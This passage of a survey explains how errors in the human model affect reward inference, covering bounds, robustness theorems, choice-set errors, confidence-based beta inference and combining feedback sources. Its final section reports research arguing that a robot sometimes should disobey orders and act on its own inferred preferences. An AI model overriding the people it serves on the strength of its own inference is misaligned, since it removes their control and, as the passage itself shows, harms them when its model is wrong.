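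Optimism was the most informative bias in the random MDPs, at a strength where a person would treat a 50% chance of gaining 1 as a 96% chance. The second most informative was an "illusion of control" of $n = 0.1$, which is the opposite of an illusion of control because the person treats an 80% chance as 53%. These results show only that a bias can help, because Chan and colleagues picked the best of several strengths for each bias, and many of the other strengths made people harder to learn from.

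One proposal is to train people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This seems risky because the benefit depends on the robot having a precise model of the bias, and people may not imitate a bias precisely. In the driving example, the informative demonstrations were the ones that went off the road.

### When small errors stay small

Chan and colleagues compared a few specific wrong models. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked more generally whether improving a human model always improves the inferred rewards.

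The KL divergence measures the error in the human model. For each action the person might take, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the action's true probability and the probability the model assigns to it, then averages these logarithms according to how often the person takes each action. It is zero if the model is perfect. The reward depends on parameters θ, and the error in the inferred reward is the squared distance between the true θ and the learner's estimate.

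Their first theorem shows that when actions are continuous, such as how far to push a throttle, a person can be as close to the model as one likes while the learner's estimate is wildly wrong. Suppose the learner observes someone set the throttle to 0.731. Under one particular reward function, that person might be unusually likely to choose settings between 0.7309999 and 0.7310001. This range is so narrow that the person's behavior across all settings is almost identical to the model's. But the observed setting is strong evidence for that reward function, and the learner misses it because its model doesn't include this preference.

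(The paper states that the squared error can exceed half of its largest possible value. This can't be right for an estimate in the middle of the range, since nothing in the range is far enough away. The construction guarantees about a quarter, which is still a huge error.)

The quirk has to fall exactly where the data are. A person with the quirk would also rarely show it, because only a tiny share of their actions would fall in such a narrow window. Hong and colleagues agree that such a case is unlikely in practice.

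Their second theorem is more hopeful. Suppose that the log-probability of each action, as a function of θ, is a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount $c$. This property is called strong log-concavity. Then, on average,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $\theta^*$ is the truth, $\hat\theta$ is the estimate and $D$ is the average KL divergence in the situations the person encounters.

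With unlimited data, the learner chooses the $\hat\theta$ that best fits the person's behaviour. The true $\theta^*$ fits less well, but its average log-probability is at most $D$ lower, because even a perfect description of the person's behaviour would score exactly $D$ higher than $\theta^*$. If the average log-probability has curvature $c$ as a function of $\theta$, then $\theta^*$ must be close to $\hat\theta$ when $D$ is small.

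This is more reassuring when $c$ is larger. Suppose a person picks an apple over a banana 65% of the time, but a Boltzmann model with β = 1 predicts 70% from the true reward gap of 0.85. A learner using that model infers a gap of 0.62, an error of 0.23. If the designer knows that the gap is between −1 and 1, $c$ is 0.197 and the theorem limits the error to 0.24. If the gap could be as large as 5, $c$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to 1.3. The hill becomes nearly flat when preferences are strong, because someone with a strong preference almost always makes the same choice.

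Log-concavity can also fail outright. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid. Moving up gives access to a reward of θ and another of 10 − θ, so it is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up could therefore have either a low θ or a high one.

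### Wrong dynamics and wrong discounting

Hong and colleagues also work out what the bound implies for two specific biases. If the person's beliefs about the transition probabilities differ from the learner's by at most $\Delta_P$, then

$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. If the person discounts by $\gamma^*$ and the learner assumes $\tilde\gamma$, then

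$$D \le \frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

Both limits shrink to zero as the learner's assumption approaches the truth, but they are far too loose to use as estimates. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, the second formula limits the divergence to 500. That rules out nothing for a model that gives every action a probability of at least 1%, because its divergence can't exceed 4.6 anyway.

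The simulations are better evidence. Hong and colleagues gradually made a simulated person either more overconfident or more short-sighted in grids with a distant goal, a smaller reward nearby and lava to avoid. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew at most in proportion to the divergence. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander when simulated players misjudged the effect of their thrusters or were still learning the game.

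A further test used real behaviour, recorded from ten people playing Lunar Lander with the landing pad in different places. The players tended to underestimate gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner had to infer the pad's location. Its estimates improved steadily as its human model changed from a near-optimal player to an accurate model of these people, with no sign of a small modelling error causing a large mistake.

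This is a fairly easy test, partly because the learner had only one number to infer. Hong and colleagues trained one network to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the "human". They then improved the learner's model by mixing in more and more of that same network, so the model was bound to end up correct. A designer who adds loss aversion to a model that lacks both loss aversion and myopia isn't moving straight toward the correct model, and the test doesn't show that each such step would help.

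### When small errors become large

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Skalse and Abate object to treating reward functions as lists of numbers and measuring error by the distance between them. Multiplying every reward by 100 can create a large distance without changing anyone's preferences, while two reward functions that are both close to zero are close to each other even if they represent opposite preferences.

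They therefore compare how two reward functions rank every possible policy. The distance between the functions is 0 if the rankings are the same, 1 if they are reversed, and about 0.5 if the functions are unrelated. A small distance limits how much a person could lose if a system optimised the wrong reward function.

Let $f$ be the learner's human model and $g$ the way the person really behaves, where each turns a reward function into a policy. Skalse and Abate call $f$ robust to $g$, with tolerance ε, if four conditions hold:

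- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most ε. Here $R_2$ is the truth and $R_1$ is what the learner infers.
- Whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most ε, so the learner would do well if its model were right.
- The person never behaves in a way that the model considers impossible.
- The model really is wrong, meaning that $f$ and $g$ differ.

They prove that a Boltzmann learner passes this test only when the person it learns from acts exactly like a Boltzmann-rational person with a slightly different reward function. A wrong β is harmless by this standard, because it only rescales the rewards. But a learner with even a slightly wrong discount factor or transition function fails the test for every ε below 0.5.

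Suppose a driver can stay on the main road, which is worth 0, or take a detour through a village. The detour gives a reward of $a$ on the way in and $b$ one step later, on the way out. The driver's discount factor is 0.9, so the detour is worth $a + 0.9b$ to them. The true rewards are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and with β = 1 the driver takes the detour 73% of the time.

A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.91 looks for rewards that satisfy $a + 0.91b = 1$. It might choose the true values, which satisfy this equation, but so do $a = -181$ and $b = 200$. If it chose those instead, it would get the driver's preference backwards, because they make the detour worth −1 under the driver's real discount factor.

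Wrong transition probabilities cause the same problem. Suppose an action has a 50% chance of each of two outcomes, both worth 1, and the learner thinks the chances are 51% and 49%. Rewards of 99 and −101 also average 1 under the learner's odds, but they average −1 under the real ones.

As long as the learner uses its wrong discount factor on the same roads, the errors in the discount factor and the inferred rewards cancel, and it recommends the detour, as the driver would. The recommendations can go wrong when someone uses the inferred rewards with the right discount factor or in a different town. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* finds that when a standard human model is correct, the rewards inferred with it are safe to use in the original environment but may still be unsafe in a new one.

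Skalse and Abate also prove that continuous human models, including the Boltzmann model, aren't generally robust to small changes in behaviour. Someone with a slight preference for apples behaves almost identically to someone with a slight preference for bananas, so a tiny error can lead us to infer the wrong preference. Requiring large rewards doesn't rule out weak preferences, because large rewards can cancel out, as they do in the village.

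### Which result applies?

The two papers are compatible because they let the learner consider different sets of reward functions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single value of θ, which in their experiments is the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and require every one that fits the data to be close to the true one.

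The village example illustrates both results. If the designer knows that the only reward comes on the way out, then $a$ is 0 and the learner only has to infer $b$. When the true value of $b$ is 1.11, the learner's wrong discount factor leads it to infer 1.10, an error of about 1%. If the designer instead knows only that no reward is larger than 10, the wrong discount factor can change the value of the detour by at most 0.1, which could reverse a weak preference but not a strong one.

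Lang and colleagues' guarantee for evaluators with false beliefs fits this pattern, because it applies only if the feedback determines the values.

Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, but they warn that this is difficult because the set must still include the true one. If the driver really does dread the village and love the countryside behind it, a designer who has ruled out large offsetting rewards will still infer the wrong values, this time because the true reward function was excluded.

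The pessimistic theorems also concern the worst case and don't estimate how often a real learner would go wrong. A learner that prefers simple reward functions, for example, would choose 1 and 0 over −181 and 200. The theorems do show that a designer can't get a guarantee just by making the discount factor more accurate. That matters in practice because published estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary a good deal.

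Hong and colleagues' results therefore seem more relevant to a robot that infers a few numbers, such as how far to keep a mug from a laptop. Skalse and Abate's warning is more relevant to a system that uses a large neural network to represent whatever a person might want and then applies the result in new situations.

### Options the person never had

A model can describe perfectly how people choose but be wrong about which options they were choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger bag beside it. A robot that assumes they saw both bags will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

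If someone picks an option that is missing from the robot's model of their choices, the robot can detect an error. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where the person's choice doesn't reveal the error. They simulated people who demonstrated routes across grids with lava, and gave the robot an incorrect set of routes that the person could have shown. Regret is how much worse the robot did than a robot given the person's real options, so negative regret means that the mistake helped.

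| The robot's mistake | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds options the person didn't have | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

When the best option was available to the person, mistakes about which options they considered did almost no harm on average. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average harm is exactly zero under certain conditions. Suppose someone would pick the same route from a short list as from a longer one. If a robot does worse by assuming the long list when the short one is right, it does better by assuming the short list when the long one is right, and the effects cancel out if both mistakes are equally common. In practice they may not be, because designers probably overestimate how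 many options people consider more often than they underestimate it.

Leaving out options also tended to make the robot too confident, while adding them tended to make it too cautious.

The last row is the dangerous case. Suppose someone who prefers both pizza and pasta to liver reaches a canteen late, finds only liver and tripe left, and takes the liver. A robot that thinks the options were pizza, pasta and liver would conclude that liver is their favourite of the three, when it is their least favourite. If the robot's list had also included tripe, it would at least have learned correctly that they prefer liver to tripe.

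The average regret of 2.059 comes from 24 simulated cases and depends heavily on a few extreme ones, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. The typical regret was zero in every row. The average is very uncertain, with a standard error of about 1.3, but the canteen example shows that the reversal is real.

Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a generous list of options, because a complete reversal is possible only when the list omits something the person really considered. This seems sensible, but extra options can also mislead the robot. In another test, simulated people considered only routes that ended at the goal, because they took "goal" to mean the end of the task. The robot assumed they had also considered routes that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. It therefore treated the person's route through lava as a deliberate choice, and its regret was 0.666. A longer list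 would not have helped, because the error came from including a route the person had never considered.

### Why more data does not help

Collecting more data, the usual remedy for a bad estimate, may not correct values inferred with a wrong human model. Steinhardt and Evans explain why in their 2017 essay *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Machine learning is good at predicting observable things such as choices, but it offers much less assurance about the preferences behind them, which it never observes.

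Suppose someone values the apple 2 more than the banana, and β is 1, but they answer 10% of questions at random. They pick the apple 84.3% of the time. A learner that leaves out the random answers will infer a gap of 1.68, which predicts exactly that 84.3%.

After 100 answers, the learner's 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 1.1 to 2.2, which includes the true value. After 10,000 answers, the interval has narrowed to about 1.62 to 1.73 and no longer includes the true value, because the extra data reduces the uncertainty without correcting the error caused by the wrong model.

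Steinhardt and Evans also worry that a learner often sees each person for only a short time. A learner that watches a student for one evening in May might conclude that the student loves revising chemistry. Recordings of a thousand other students on the same evening would seem to confirm this, but following one student into July would show that they stopped revising once the exam was over.

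## Can a learner detect that its human model is wrong?

A learner with the wrong human model can grow more confident with every observation, because Bayes' rule only compares the candidate reward functions with one another. If the observed behaviour has a probability of one in a million under one candidate and one in a billion under the others, the first gets nearly all of the posterior, even if it explains the behaviour badly.

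A correct human model can still assign a low probability to the observed behaviour, just as any particular sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. The learner therefore needs a baseline for comparison, and the simplest is random choice. If random choice explains someone's behaviour better than every candidate reward function does, the human model may be wrong.

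### Inferring β and the reward together

In the Boltzmann model, random choice means that β is zero. The learner can therefore treat β as unknown and infer it along with the reward parameters θ. After observing a choice $c$, it updates both:

$$P(\theta, \beta \mid c) \propto P(c \mid \theta, \beta)\, P(\theta, \beta)$$

If no reward function fits the behaviour, a learner that infers both the reward parameters θ and the rationality parameter β shifts probability to low values of β, at which choices are nearly random. Random choices carry no information about θ, so the learner's beliefs about θ hardly change. Unlike calibration on known rewards, this method doesn't require the learner to know what the person wants, but the learner must still fix the overall scale of the rewards.

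Suppose a robot is learning how to carry coffee across a desk. It thinks the person cares either about keeping the cup away from a laptop or about keeping it close to the table, and that β is either 5 or 0. All four combinations are equally likely at first. There are three possible paths:

- The laptop path is worth 1 to someone who cares about the laptop and 0 to someone who cares about the table.
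- The table path is worth 0 and 1.
- The third path keeps the cup away from the person's body, which the robot knows nothing about. It happens to run fairly low, so it is worth 0 and 0.3.

| Demonstration | Reward it favours | Probability if β is fixed at 5 | Probability if β is inferred | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop path, once | Laptop | 99% | 80% | 40% |
| Laptop path, three times | Laptop | Over 99.9% | 96% | 7% |
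| Body path, once | Table | 81% | 52% | 95% |
| Body path, three times | Table | 99% | 50% | Over 99.9% |

With β fixed, the robot becomes almost certain that someone protecting their clothes cares about the table. If it infers β instead, its beliefs end up where they started, but it learns a little more slowly from demonstrations its model can explain.

### Predicting where people will walk

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) treats β as a measure of the robot's confidence in its model of the person, not of the person's rationality. Someone who steps around a coffee spill is behaving sensibly, but a drone's model can't account for the detour if it doesn't include the spill.

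The drone assumes that people take the shortest route to a known goal. If the goal is 10 metres ahead, a one-metre step sideways adds about 1.05 metres to the trip. That step is about 36,000 times less likely than a step straight ahead at β = 10, but only 5% less likely at β = 0.05. One sideways step is therefore enough to remove almost all of the drone's confidence in its assumption. Between observations, the drone's belief about β drifts back towards uniform, so its confidence can recover once the person is predictable again.

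The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people, then simulated a drone flying through each recording. They compared inferring β with fixing it at 0.05 or 10. When people walked straight to a known goal, the three versions did about equally well. When people avoided a spill, the drone that inferred β kept farther away from them and reached its destination sooner. When people walked to a goal that the drone didn't know about, the drone that inferred β kept about the same distance from them as the other two versions but finished several seconds faster.

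The drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people at the spill, which is odd because it should have been the most cautious. This is possibly because a very spread-out prediction gives each spot a small probability, which can fall below the drone's 1% limit on collision risk. The study also didn't include moderate fixed values such as 1, so the advantage over a well-chosen constant could be smaller.

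Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues also propose that a robot's trust in its predictions should depend on how accurate they currently are (*Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*). *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for this kind of inference.

The idea also works with predictors that don't infer rewards. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies it to a neural network that predicts how other drivers will move. In one scene, the network expects a car at an intersection to wait because the cars around it are waiting, but the car pulls out early. If an approaching vehicle travelling at 21 metres per second tracks the network's accuracy, it detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, 2.3 seconds before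 reaching it. Otherwise, it detects the danger only 5.83 metres before the line and crashes. This single scene doesn't show how often the method helps.

### Corrections the robot can't explain

In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm as it carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's model included efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. It allowed 19 weightings of these features and nine values of the rationality parameter β, from 0.01 to 100.

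When the researchers told people to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave the robot high confidence in the right weights. When they told people to keep the cup away from their own body, which the robot had no feature to represent, the robot spread its belief almost evenly over the weights and inferred the lowest values of β.

The method was less reliable in two other tests. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence from one of these paths that the person cared about the laptop. When people tried to keep the cup close to the table, the robot had the right feature but too little confidence in it. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to the table immediately and then slides along it, but most people lowered the cup gradually. A single demonstration therefore produced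 low confidence, though pooling all 12 demonstrations solved this.

The full calculation is too slow to run while someone is pushing the arm. For corrections, Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β from how efficient the push was:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2)}$$

Here $u$ is the person's push, $u^*$ is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is how much the person minds the effort.

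Suppose $k$ is 7, λ is 1 and the push has size 2. If the person is moving the cup towards the table, a push of 1.9 might have changed its height just as much, which gives an estimate of 9.0. If they are turning the cup upright and the robot's model includes only height, a push of 0.5 might have had the same effect on height. The estimate is then 0.93, which suggests that the push was meant to correct something other than height.

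The robot uses this estimate to judge how likely its features are to explain the push, and it learns less from the push when that likelihood is low. This requires examples of pushes for which the researchers knew what the person was trying to correct.

Twelve more people then corrected the cup's height and angle, both with a robot that had the relevant feature and with one that didn't. When the feature was missing, inferring β brought the robot's path significantly closer to the desired one (p = 0.001). When the feature was present, it made no significant difference. People also reported less unintended learning (p = 0.0046), but they didn't rate the robot as significantly better at doing the task the way they wanted (p = 0.348), which makes sense because ignoring a correction doesn't teach the robot what the person wanted.

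### Checking the model's predictions

A low β can mean that the person is careless, that the robot lacks a feature, or that the person has a bias the model leaves out. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a flaw in the Boltzmann model itself.

Repeating the question can help a learner detect that its human model is wrong. In the coffee example, someone choosing at random would take each path a third of the time, so the chance of them taking the body path ten times in a row is 1 in 59,049. The learner would still settle on β = 0, because its other explanations fit even worse. But behaviour this consistent can't plausibly be random, so the learner's model is probably missing something.

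Statisticians use posterior predictive checks to look for such problems. The learner draws reward functions and values of β from its posterior, simulates the choices they imply, and checks whether the real choices look like the simulated ones.

The same check can expose the ranking error described earlier, in which the best Bradley-Terry fit put answer B ahead of the better but more technical answer A. That fit predicts that people prefer A to B 47% of the time (the real figure was 60%), A to C 73% (really 60%) and B to C 75% (really 88%). With 100 votes on each pair, errors this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. If the data had included only votes between A and B, a single reward gap would have fitted them perfectly and the check would have found no error.

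Reward models for chatbots are harder to check because they are so flexible. If each answer appears in only one comparison, a large enough network can fit every label, so problems can show up only on held-out comparisons. But held-out comparisons from the same labellers contain the same biases. If labellers favour confident answers, a reward model that has learned to score confident answers highly will predict their held-out choices correctly, and the test won't reveal the bias.

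A better test is to change the conditions under which people choose. For example, delaying two payments by the same number of days can expose a learner that wrongly assumes exponential discounting. For chatbot answers, researchers could train the learner on quick judgments and test it on judgments from people who had time to check the facts. A mismatch between its predictions and those judgments would reveal a problem, but wouldn't show which judgments to trust.

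Some recent work on RLHF adjusts β, but this doesn't solve the problem. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* uses a separate β for each crowdworker, which can make a careful worker with unusual tastes look careless. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses a language-model judge, so it can account only for biases that the judge is able to identify.

No check of fit can detect a bias that produces the same choices as a different preference. The person with the swapped lunch bags, for example, chooses just as a careful apple-lover would, so the learner infers a high β and does not detect the error.

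### When two sources disagree

Asking that person which fruit they like would expose the problem. If the human models are right, adding a second source of data should help narrow down the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that when two sources have different ambiguities about the reward, combining them leaves less ambiguity than either does alone. A strong contradiction between the sources is therefore a sign that at least one human model is wrong.

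*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may say this to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but keep giving in to temptation.

Multiplying the probabilities from the two sources can give a silly answer. Suppose a learner starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to want toast, cake or pasta. From her words alone, it would give toast 98%, pasta 1.99% and cake 0.01%. From her meals alone, it would give cake 98%, pasta 1.99% and toast 0.01%. Combining them gives pasta 67%, although it gets only 1.99% from either source alone.

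Averaging the reward functions inferred from a person's statements and choices hides the conflict between them. Suppose Alice says she wants the shortest flight but usually books cheap ones, and the options are \$1 for 9 hours, \$2 for 5, \$6 for 2 and \$9 for 1. If the reward function inferred from her statements weights time nine times as heavily as money, and the one inferred from her bookings does the reverse, an assistant that optimizes their average will pick the \$2 flight, with no sign that it should ask her first.

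Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose falling back on a broader set of reward functions. Their method, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), simulates someone who pursues one of the two inferred reward functions some of the time and the other the rest of the time. It then finds a single reward function that would explain this mixed behaviour, and repeats the process with different proportions. They prove that optimising any of the resulting reward functions is at least as good for Alice as optimising the worse of the two originals, but this guarantee is weak if both originals are bad.

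How cautious a system should be depends on how wrong its sources might be. In a simulated kitchen, flour can become pasta or dough, and dough can become cake or toast. One source of information about Alice's preferences strongly favours cake, the other strongly favours toast, and both mildly favour pasta. A cautious system that uses MIRD should make dough, which it needs for both cake and toast, and then wait. A broader version of the method allows that both sources may be wrong about her favourite and that she may want pasta, so the system should leave the flour alone. The tests involved no real people.

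### When should a system defer?

A system that suspects its model is wrong could do what it is told. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's preferences and acts on those. It proves that if the robot's model is right and the person is not perfectly rational, the best possible robot sometimes disobeys.

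Suppose an apple is worth 2 more to Ann than a banana, but she asks for a banana by mistake 12% of the time. A robot that has learned her preference and always brings an apple gains her an average of 0.24 per order compared with an obedient robot. Now suppose instead that Ann never makes mistakes, and that she asks for a banana 12% of the time because she is baking banana bread, which makes a banana worth 2 more to her than an apple. A robot whose model leaves out baking sees the same orders and still always brings an apple, but this now leaves her worse off by an average of 0.24 per order.

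In simulations, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than they needed to be, but still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. They also favour a robot that uses the single best-fitting reward function, because a wrong β doesn't change what such a robot does.

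Such a robot can also test for missing features. After one order, it should nearly always find a reward function that makes that order the best choice. Suppose a robot knows only the sizes of three coffees and assumes that people like either larger or smaller ones. Someone orders the medium because it is the only one that fits their car's cup holder. No weight on size makes the medium best, so the robot must be missing a feature.

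In one test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how many of them it could have explained individually. If it could explain nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate. Otherwise, it keeps obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

The test would not help Ann, because a robot can easily explain a single order for an apple or a banana. Adding features makes a robot more obedient, but it also lets the robot explain more orders, which makes its remaining gaps harder to detect.

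Bobu and colleagues suggest different ways for a robot to respond when its model can't explain what someone does. A robot working with a person could stop and ask, while one that is helping with a task could ignore a correction and carry on. Ignoring it seems risky if the person is pushing a hot drink away from their body. Following the correction this time, without inferring anything about the person's general preferences, would often be safer.

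Even the rule that a confused learner should obey needs exceptions. Milli and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. A car that always obeyed when confused would hand control to the child.
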